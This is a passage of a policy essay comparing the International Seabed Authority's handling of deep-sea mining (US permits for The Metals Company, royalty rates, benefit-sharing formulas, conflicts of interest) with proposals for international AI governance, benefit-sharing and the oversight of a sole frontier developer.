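The Metals Company's *TMC Welcomes Unanimous Decisions by International Tribunal* (2026) presents the order as a victory, which it was on procedure, but the order also helps the Authority on one point. In ITLOS's *Case Concerning an Inquiry by the International Seabed Authority* (2026), the judges noted that a contractor "acquires no independent legal title to the resources of the Area". NORI's rights come entirely from the Convention and its contract, so it has nothing it could lawfully transfer to an American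 permit holder. The Chamber has not yet decided the main case, and the inquiry continues.

Two days after the order, the Council extended NORI's exploration contract until July 2031. Louisa Casson of Greenpeace, quoted by the environmental news site Mongabay, called this a "dangerous precedent". The Council had limited room to refuse, because the Authority had promised the Chamber that it would keep the extension separate from the inquiry, and the Commission had found that NORI met the criteria. Still, a corporate group had lost nothing a year after asking another government for permission to mine seabed under the Authority's control.

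The group went to court partly to protect NORI's extension, which shows that the Authority's contracts are still worth having alongside an American permit. As long as NORI holds the contract, the Authority cannot give the same seabed to a rival, while an American permit would keep out other American companies, so the two together would protect the overlapping sites better than either alone. The Authority therefore has some leverage, since it could threaten to end the contract. But if it did end the contract, it would lose most of its influence over the group, and TMC USA could still go ahead.

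### Does the common heritage principle bind a non-party?

A treaty binds only the states that join it, so the Authority's supporters rely on customary law, which binds states in general because most states follow its rules and regard them as legally required.

Their case begins with the 1970 Declaration of Principles, which the United States voted for and no state opposed. Most of the world's states have since joined the Authority, including the other seven countries in the 1984 Understanding. In more than half a century, nobody has mined the Area commercially without international approval. The July order adds some support, because the judges described common heritage as a foundational principle that determines the Area's legal status. But they were interpreting the Convention in a dispute between the Authority and its contractor, and did not decide whether the principle binds the United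 States.

The American position is that a state is free to mine unless it gives up that freedom by treaty. Even if a customary rule has since developed, defenders of this position can invoke the "persistent objector" doctrine, under which a new customary rule does not bind a state that consistently objected while the rule was forming. The United States denied that the moratorium resolution was binding, passed the 1980 Act, voted against the Convention and never ratified it.

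The United States has not been a consistent opponent of the seabed system. It signed the 1994 Agreement and took part in the Authority as a provisional member until 1998, and several of its presidents wanted to join the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. However, a government may try to join a treaty because it thinks the treaty does not yet bind it.

The United States accepts that no state may claim any part of the deep seabed as its own, and the 1980 Act disclaims sovereignty. A second rule, often confused with the first, is that nobody may mine without permission from the Authority. This rule is much harder to establish as customary law, because it would oblige a state to apply to an organization it never joined, pay its fees and accept decisions in which it had no vote. The developing states' best reply is that the first rule means little without the second, since a company that removes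 all the nodules from a site has taken everything of value there without anyone claiming the seabed.

Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, takes a position in between. He argues that the rules on who may mine can be separated from the rules on pollution, and that customary law binds the United States to the rules on pollution. So even if the United States were free to license a mine, it would have to assess the environmental impact beforehand and take care to prevent harm. He also makes the practical point that mining stirs up clouds of sediment, which drift beyond the boundaries of any licensed area. He writes that the United States "has begun to license" commercial mining. That claim is premature, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

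No international court can order the United States to stop unless the United States accepts the court's jurisdiction. The Authority's Council could ask the Seabed Disputes Chamber for an advisory opinion, as Mathlouthi suggests. The United States could ignore the opinion, but banks and smelters in other countries might heed it.

### Title, banks and smelters

Parties to the Convention can resist without going to court, because Article 137 bars them from recognizing anyone's rights to minerals taken from the Area outside the treaty's rules. Shipping nodules from an American-licensed mine to a smelter in Japan or South Korea would therefore put the smelter's government in an awkward position. The Authority might argue that the supplier did not own the metal, and a bank that had lent against the cargo might have its security disputed.

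This restraint would be weaker if the nodules went straight to the United States. PJ Media reports that The Metals Company is considering both existing overseas plants and new American ones. Using overseas plants would save it the cost of building its own, but American plants would avoid most of the legal risk. Perera counts a processing contract among the main pieces of missing evidence, because it would show whether an experienced business was willing to accept the company's title to the nodules.

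The Metals Company's shareholders seem less worried than one might expect. Its shares rose 13 per cent on 9 November, when it announced the new date for the certification decision, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). But buying shares, which can be sold the next day, is a much smaller commitment than making a loan that a mine will take years to repay.

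The biggest change since 2025 is that the American government no longer hopes to join the treaty and now treats seabed metal as a matter of national security, mainly because China dominates the refining of several of the same metals. Van Dyke reports that the White House, the Department of Energy and the Coast Guard are involved in NOAA's effort. A government this committed could replace cautious investors by lending the money itself or agreeing to buy the metal. Secure title would then matter much less, because the buyer would be the same government that issued the permit.

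The treaty therefore restrained the United States as long as mining looked unprofitable and American governments wanted to join. Since then, other countries' refusal to recognize American permits has probably made it more expensive for the United States to mine on its own, but the country is still preparing to do so.

### AI development lies inside states

The Area lies in no state's territory, so any country with a suitable ship can reach it and no country can lawfully keep the others out. By contrast, companies develop frontier AI on land, and most of the leading ones are in the United States or China. Each of these two governments has full legal power over what happens in its own territory.

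Rules on AI would be easier to enforce in a country that joins than rules on seabed mining are. The Authority has no police and can barely observe what happens under 5,000 metres of water, but a government could ban large training runs, inspect data centres and prosecute offenders under its ordinary laws. China already has some of the regulatory system this would require. Since 2023 its companies have had to pass a security assessment before offering many generative AI services to the public.

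If the United States or China refuses to join an AI treaty, other countries' membership cannot make up for it. The Convention could take effect without most of the states able to mine and bring them in later, but an AI treaty that 170 states had ratified without the United States and China would leave most frontier developers free to continue. The treaty could require both countries to ratify before it took effect, but then either could block it. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests has this problem because it cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and several, including the United States and China, have not.

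Doubts about legal title, which helped to restrain seabed investors for decades, would hardly worry an AI company in a country outside the treaty. Its own country's laws would protect its computers, models and customer contracts, and it could earn a great deal without selling anything abroad.

Other countries would have to rely on different kinds of pressure. They could refuse to buy the company's services, though this would hurt their own businesses too. They could also withhold chips and chipmaking equipment, which would give them some of the leverage that America's partners had over Intelsat. But withholding chips and equipment would stop working if the outsider built its own complete chip industry, as China is trying to do.

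Neither the United States nor China has accepted a binding limit on its own companies' most advanced training. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. This comes close to rejecting an exclusive international developer outright. China has been friendlier to international institutions, and in July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organization for cooperation on AI. But the proposal covered coordination and wider access to the technology, and included no requirement that Chinese companies hand over their work.

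The United States and China have agreed on something narrower. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. That statement was not legally binding and did not require any company to give up a product. An exclusive developer would need both governments to close down the most valuable part of an industry and trust each other to keep it closed. Neither talks nor voluntary promises by companies would achieve that.

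A state can also withdraw its consent. The United States signed the 1994 Agreement under one president and began preparing to mine outside it under another. A state that left the seabed regime would still need years to build machinery and would face the problem of legal title to the minerals. Leaving an AI treaty might allow a state to resume training within months if it had kept its data centres and researchers. MacAskill's plan to spread the computing power among the founding countries would make leaving harder.

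The seabed dispute may soon provide better evidence. If NOAA issued a permit, the company mined, and a smelter in a member country of the Authority bought the nodules without its government objecting, the Authority's exclusive control would have failed to bind a capable state. If the company could sell only to American buyers, or had to pay much higher interest than a miner in Cook Islands waters, where nobody disputes the title, the regime would still be putting outsiders at a disadvantage. A permit that led to no mine would be ambiguous evidence, because metal prices could explain the outcome equally well.

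None of these results would show whether a government would give up frontier AI. The most informative evidence would be a leading country accepting a binding ban on the largest training runs, letting foreigners verify compliance, and keeping the ban in force after one of its own companies stood to profit from breaking it.

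## Whether sharing the proceeds needs an international operator

A body that manages a common resource can earn money by running the business itself or by charging others to run it. An operator keeps the profits in good years but bears the losses in bad ones. A royalty, a percentage of the value of what miners produce, brings in a smaller but steadier income and doesn't require the body to buy ships.

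Suppose a mine produces metal worth $1.4 billion a year at a total cost of $1.1 billion (an invented figure). The Enterprise would make $300 million a year if it owned the mine, while a royalty of 7.5 per cent on the value of another miner's metal would bring the Authority $105 million. If metal prices fell by a quarter, the Enterprise would lose $50 million, but the royalty would still bring in about $79 million unless the miner shut down.

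The Convention provided for both methods in the Area, but it relied on charging alone for another part of the seabed. Some countries' continental shelves extend more than 200 nautical miles from the coast, and Article 82 lets those countries exploit the minerals beyond that distance in return for payments through the Authority. They pay nothing for the first five years of production at a site, then 1 per cent of the value of production, rising each year to 7 per cent from the twelfth year. The Authority must share this money among the member states, and no international operator is involved.

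### What contractors would pay

In 1982 the conference set the charges for mining in the Area in Annex III. A contractor starting commercial production had to choose between a charge on the value of its metal and a lower charge combined with a share of its profits. The 1994 Agreement replaced these rates with principles. Payments must be fair to both sides, simple to administer, and within the range that miners on land pay for the same or similar minerals. The Authority may use a royalty alone or add a share of profits.

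Delegates have still not agreed on the new rates. In *A Framework for the Common Heritage Fund*, a consultant's report for the Authority, Cooper assumes a two-stage royalty based on the negotiations so far. The table applies the old and new rates to the same mine.

| | 1982: charge only | 1982: charge and profit share | Rates presumed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge on the value of the metal | 5 per cent for ten years, then 12 per cent | 2 per cent until the company recovers its investment with interest, then usually 4 per cent | 2.5 per cent for five years, then 7.5 per cent |
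| Share of mining profits | None | 35–50 per cent, then 40–70 per cent | None |
| Yearly payment on metal worth $1.4 billion | $70 million, then $168 million | Depends on profits | $35 million, then $105 million |

The profit share applied only to profits from mining, not processing. For a company producing mainly nickel, copper and cobalt, mining profits counted as at least a quarter of total profits. If the mine in the example made a profit of $300 million and that minimum applied, the Authority would have had a claim on part of $75 million.

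The percentage rose with the company's return on its investment in mining. If the $75 million was a 15 per cent return, the Authority would at first have taken 35 per cent of the first $50 million and 42.5 per cent of the rest, or about $28 million. The 2 per cent charge would have added $28 million, for a total of $56 million. This is less than the $70 million due under the simple charge, but the total would have been higher in a very profitable year.

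The presumed rates would raise less than the simple charge of 1982, and the 1994 principles limit how far governments could increase them. A rate well above what mines on land pay would violate the Agreement, even if every developing country wanted it. An operator's profits have no such limit, which is one advantage of owning the mine.

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have modelled the Authority's income from a mine producing three million dry tonnes of nodules a year. According to Cooper, their 2023 update found that each of four payment options would raise about $3.6 billion to $3.7 billion over the life of the mine, or roughly $90 million to $105 million a year. The Metals Company assumes 8.2 million tonnes a year in its plans for one of its sites, which could bring the Authority $240 million to $285 million a year. If the company mined the site under an American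 permit instead, the Authority would have no practical way to collect this money.

### From one mine to one country

The Authority can share out what it collects only after covering its running costs and paying part of the remainder into a fund for developing countries whose mines on land lose business to seabed mining. Nobody has settled the size of that fund, but Cooper cites an illustrative assumption by Daniel Wilde and colleagues that the fund would receive 25 per cent of mining revenue.

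The Authority's Finance Committee regards one formula for sharing the proceeds, the geometric mean formula, as a useful starting point. In the published results, a country's share is proportional to its population divided by its income per person. Nigeria has 1.98 times as many people as Egypt, and Egypt's income per person is 1.34 times Nigeria's, so Nigeria's share is 2.65 times Egypt's (1.98 × 1.34). The minimum share is about 0.01 per cent and the maximum is 16.31 per cent. The maximum lowers India's share, which would otherwise be more than a quarter.

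For the mine with revenue of $1.4 billion, the calculation from the sixth year of production would be:

1. A royalty of 7.5 per cent brings in $105 million.
2. The Authority deducts its running costs, currently about $13.5 million a year, which leaves $91.5 million.
3. The fund for mining countries takes 25 per cent of the original $105 million, or about $26.3 million, which leaves $65.3 million.
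4. Nigeria receives 3.657 per cent of this, or about $2.4 million.

That is about one US cent for each Nigerian. Fiji, which qualifies for the minimum share, would receive about $7,500. During the first five years, when the royalty is only 2.5 per cent, Nigeria would receive less than $500,000. The Authority's costs would rise once it had mines to inspect, so these figures may be too high.

More mines would increase each country's share, but not by enough to matter much to a national budget. Bombaka and Tippet's *Equity, Benefit-Sharing and Financial Architecture in the International Seabed Area* estimates the royalties from six mines. The average African country would receive $344,000 a year in 2028–2030 and $3.4 million a year in 2036–2056, in 2018 dollars. The average Pacific island state would receive $46,000 and $468,000 a year in the same periods. Greenpeace, which opposes deep-sea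 mining, commissioned the paper, and the paper's timetable for mining already looks too early.

But the estimates are not obviously too low. They imply total royalties of about $704 million a year in the later period, or $117 million per mine. This is more than MIT's average, so Bombaka and Tippet seem to have deducted little or nothing before dividing the money.

They also used a newer formula, under which Brazil would receive about 3.4 per cent of the total, compared with 1 per cent under the one above. The choice of formula therefore matters a good deal to individual countries, but it cannot increase the total.

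Bombaka and Tippet contrast these sums with the 94 to 98 per cent of revenue that would go to the mining companies. The companies would have to pay for ships, crews and processing plants out of their share, which makes the contrast less damning.

### The Common Heritage Fund

In 1971 the UN Secretary-General warned that dividing small sums among many governments would do little good. The same concern led to the idea of a Common Heritage Fund, which would spend the money on shared purposes. In July 2025 the Authority's Assembly asked the Secretariat to develop the idea as one option for distributing the proceeds.

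Cooper proposes a trust account within the Authority that would make two kinds of grant. Each eligible country could apply for money up to a limit set by a version of the sharing formula that also counts vulnerability. A separate budget would pay for joint training and research centres. The Fund would first support research and training related to the deep seabed and the high seas, and governments would review it every five years.

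A country would have to submit a suitable proposal to receive anything, so the Fund would offer grants of up to $15,000 to help countries write their applications. That maximum is twice what Fiji would receive directly in the example above. Direct payments would be simpler and would let each government decide what it needed most.

The better argument for the Fund is that it could benefit later generations. If governments mine the nodules and spend the proceeds on everyday expenses, their successors will have neither the metal nor the money. Spending the proceeds on training and research instead might leave them something lasting.

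An endowment would protect future generations more reliably, but at a return of 3 to 4 per cent, the $65 million left in the example would earn only $2 million to $2.6 million a year. Cooper therefore recommends spending the money at first and reconsidering an endowment later.

Critics say that the Fund abandons the original aim of reducing inequality between countries and could mainly make mining easier. The Fund would fall far short of the New International Economic Order. But an Enterprise earning modest profits would also have had only a small sum to divide among about 170 countries.

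### Can mining begin before governments agree how to share?

The legal scholars Aline Jaeckel and Erik van Doorn argue that the Authority cannot lawfully approve mining until it adopts rules on sharing the benefits. The trade site Mining.com summarizes their case in *ISA rules leave seabed mining stuck without benefit sharing*. The Convention requires mining to benefit mankind as a whole, and Jaeckel and van Doorn say states cannot judge whether a mine would do so without knowing who would benefit and how. Adopting the mining rules would not be enough, because the Assembly must approve the sharing rules separately. The Council can provisionally apply mining rules but not sharing rules.

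The argument about purpose is persuasive, especially for countries that would have no other stake in a mine, but the argument from the text is weaker. Article 140 says the Authority "shall provide for" equitable sharing but sets no deadline, and the royalties would arrive years after the Council approved a mine. The difference between the two sets of rules could also support the opposite conclusion. If the Council may apply mining rules provisionally while the sharing rules must wait for the Assembly, the drafters may have expected mining to start first.

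The Seabed Disputes Chamber has not decided the question. If Jaeckel and van Doorn are right, finishing the Mining Code would not be enough for mining to begin. *Deep Sea Mining In 2026* (2026), a briefing by the law firm A&O Shearman, lists benefit-sharing among the issues still unresolved after the Council's March session.

### What money does not provide

The Group of 77 wanted skills, information and control as well as income, and Article 148 of the Convention supports this wider aim by requiring the Authority to promote developing states' participation in mining. A yearly payment would not do this. Roland Holst, in *Exploiting the deep seabed for the benefit of humankind* (2023), criticizes the assumption that royalties are the same as a benefit to humanity. She points out that the Authority's duties also include encouraging research, transferring technology and building countries' expertise.

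Her argument does not necessarily favour the Enterprise, because she also doubts that humanity needs mining to benefit from the seabed. An international operator would still be a mining company. It might train engineers from developing countries, but contractors already have to run training programmes, and the Fund's research centres could provide more training.

The argument about information is stronger. An operator would know its own costs, whereas Bombaka and Tippet could not reliably estimate the mining companies' profits from public sources.

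A simple royalty avoids much of this problem, because the Authority needs to know only how much metal a company produces and what it sells for. Inspectors can check the tonnage, and anyone can look up the price of nickel. But the Authority would not share in unusually high profits. For an industry with no commercial record, that seems acceptable in exchange for a charge that is hard to evade.

Control is harder to get without an operator. The Authority can refuse a contract or set conditions, but it cannot make a company open a mine, build a processing plant in Africa or hire particular engineers. An operator could do these things if its members were willing to pay for them. The case for an operator therefore depends on whether developing countries want to direct the industry or mainly want an income from it, which a royalty can provide.

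### A regulator that needs the money

Regulators have to be willing to stop an activity, which is difficult if it funds them. *Managing conflicts of interest at the International Seabed Authority*, published by U4, an anti-corruption research centre in Norway, raises this concern about the Authority. The same organs write the rules, award contracts and enforce them, and they must both enable mining and protect the environment. The Authority is also supposed to be funded by mining revenue eventually, which would relieve its members of the contributions they have paid for 30 years.

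Some decision-makers have had more direct interests. In 2025 nine countries sat on all of the Authority's main decision-making and advisory bodies while holding or sponsoring contracts that those bodies regulated. In 2022 the President of the Council was also the head officer of a contractor. U4 does not claim that these arrangements led to corrupt decisions, and it does not assess newspapers' specific allegations.

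The Secretariat has denied misconduct in a press release. U4 found no sign of an independent investigation and no mechanism for holding one, so the denial is difficult to check. Michael Lodge, a former Secretary-General, argued more broadly in a 2018 article that Roland Holst quotes. He said governments had decided many years ago that mining could go ahead, so reopening the question was pointless. The treaty, not the staff, did give the Authority the job of organizing mining. But a regulator must still be able to reject a harmful mine, and the treaty's general approval of mining makes independent scrutiny more important.

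A royalty creates some of this conflict even without an operator, since more mining brings in more money. The Enterprise would add to it, because the Council would judge the environmental plans of a company that belonged to its member states.

The Common Heritage Fund could create a new conflict of interest. Under draft rules from 2024, the Legal and Technical Commission would supervise contractors and also advise on projects paid for with their royalties. Cooper recommends independent reviewers, a conflict-of-interest policy and a strict separation between the people who regulate mining and those who award grants. These precautions are sensible, but the grants would still depend on mining.

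Environmental groups also worry about the companies' access to the Authority. In July 2026 the Assembly decided to give mining companies provisional observer status. The conservation group WWF told blue News (*Deep-sea mining*, 2026) that this sent the wrong signal while the Authority was investigating contractors.

### Who has a claim to the benefits of AI?

Nobody has declared AI the common heritage of mankind, so a plan to share its benefits needs some other justification. The philosophers Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that everyone in the world is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technologies, including people who did nothing to develop them. They give five reasons:

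- People have a right to essential goods such as health care and education, and technology may be the best practical way to provide them. This claim ends once their basic needs are met.
- Developers can often do an enormous amount of good at a cost that is small compared with the benefit, and it would be wrong to waste that opportunity.
- A person's chances in life depend heavily on where they were born, which is unfair, and wider access to technology could reduce the difference.
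- Every new technology builds on knowledge that people have accumulated over thousands of years, and on the work of teachers, miners and taxpayers today. Those who use this common stock should give something back.
- The world economy has rules that people cannot avoid and that strongly affect their lives, so its benefits should be distributed justly.

The argument from shared knowledge is the closest to the common heritage principle. René Cassin, who helped draft the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, already thought of science as part of the common heritage of mankind. One objection is that a farmer on a remote island may have contributed nothing to AI. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that nobody can measure each person's contribution, so the practical solution is to make sure everyone benefits. This is a good reason to include the farmer, but it does not settle how much he should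 receive.

Another objection comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who denied that people must pay for benefits they receive without asking. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that AI companies collect human knowledge on an industrial scale and make money from it, rather than receiving it passively. This is convincing for training data, though a company could respond that it already pays taxes and sells a useful product.

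They treat the right to benefit from the technology and the right to help govern it as separate. A country could therefore accept everything they say and still leave AI development to private companies, provided the companies or their governments shared enough of the gains.

### Shares, levies and access

Governments could share those gains by taxing private developers, by giving people direct access to AI systems, or by giving every country equity, as Forethought's plan would in part.

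A levy on revenue would work much like a seabed royalty. Anthropic and OpenAI together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If revenue stayed at that level, a levy at the seabed rate of 7.5 per cent would raise about $8.1 billion a year. Nigeria's share under the Authority's formula, before any deductions, would be about $296 million, more than 100 times what it would receive from the mine. A levy on profits would have raised nothing, because both companies were losing money.

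The difficulty with a levy is deciding who would collect it. The Authority can charge miners because states gave it control of the Area, whereas AI companies own their models and pay taxes at home. The American government would have to impose the levy, or allow others to do so, and then send much of the money abroad.

Equity would be worth more if AI became as profitable as investors hope. At their latest valuations, a tenth of Anthropic and OpenAI would be worth about $235 billion. But the companies cannot pay dividends out of losses, so a poor country might have to wait years for any income. Shares could also carry votes, which a levy would not, though a small shareholder could rarely change a decision.

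Direct access has no real equivalent in mining, since two countries cannot use the same kilogram of nickel, whereas many people can use the same AI model, although each use requires some computing power. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh suggest several ways to provide access, including openly released models, free services and government provision. They argue that technology can sometimes help where aid money fails, because aid often comes with conditions and institutions can take decades to reform. Mobile phones, for example, improved education and public health in poor countries.

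Access would still leave out many of the people who need it most, because two billion people have no internet connection. A provider could also cut off a country or raise its prices later. Openly released models would reduce dependence on providers, but governments could not recall a model that turned out to be dangerous. Combining access with a levy would probably reach more people than either alone, since some of the levy could pay for internet connections and electricity.

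None of these methods requires an international developer. Safety is a better reason for governments to want one, and it raises the question of who would regulate the developer.

### Could a sole developer regulate itself?

A developer without rivals might still need as much outside supervision as a private company, because its managers would want their project to succeed and perhaps a hundred member countries would be waiting for their share of the profits. If a safety test delayed a valuable product, those countries would all lose money. The Authority's members have a similar reason to want mining to start, though they stand to gain far less.

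The limits of safety testing make this more worrying. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, note that tests cannot yet establish that a system is safe, partly because nobody can anticipate every way it might cause harm. A developer that needs the income is badly placed to interpret ambiguous results. Outsiders would also have no rival's results to compare with the developer's own.

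Scholefield and colleagues review several proposals for a joint laboratory that would be the only developer allowed to build the most powerful models, but the treaty they propose separates development from supervision. Above a threshold of computing power, auditors would examine a developer's models, security and management. An international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order the developer to pause if the risks were unacceptable.

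Governments could separate an international monopoly from its regulator in the same way. The regulator would need its own experts, full access to the developer's systems and a budget that did not depend on the developer's sales. Members would have to fund the regulator through fixed contributions. The Authority's members pay similar contributions now and hope that mining revenue will eventually replace them.
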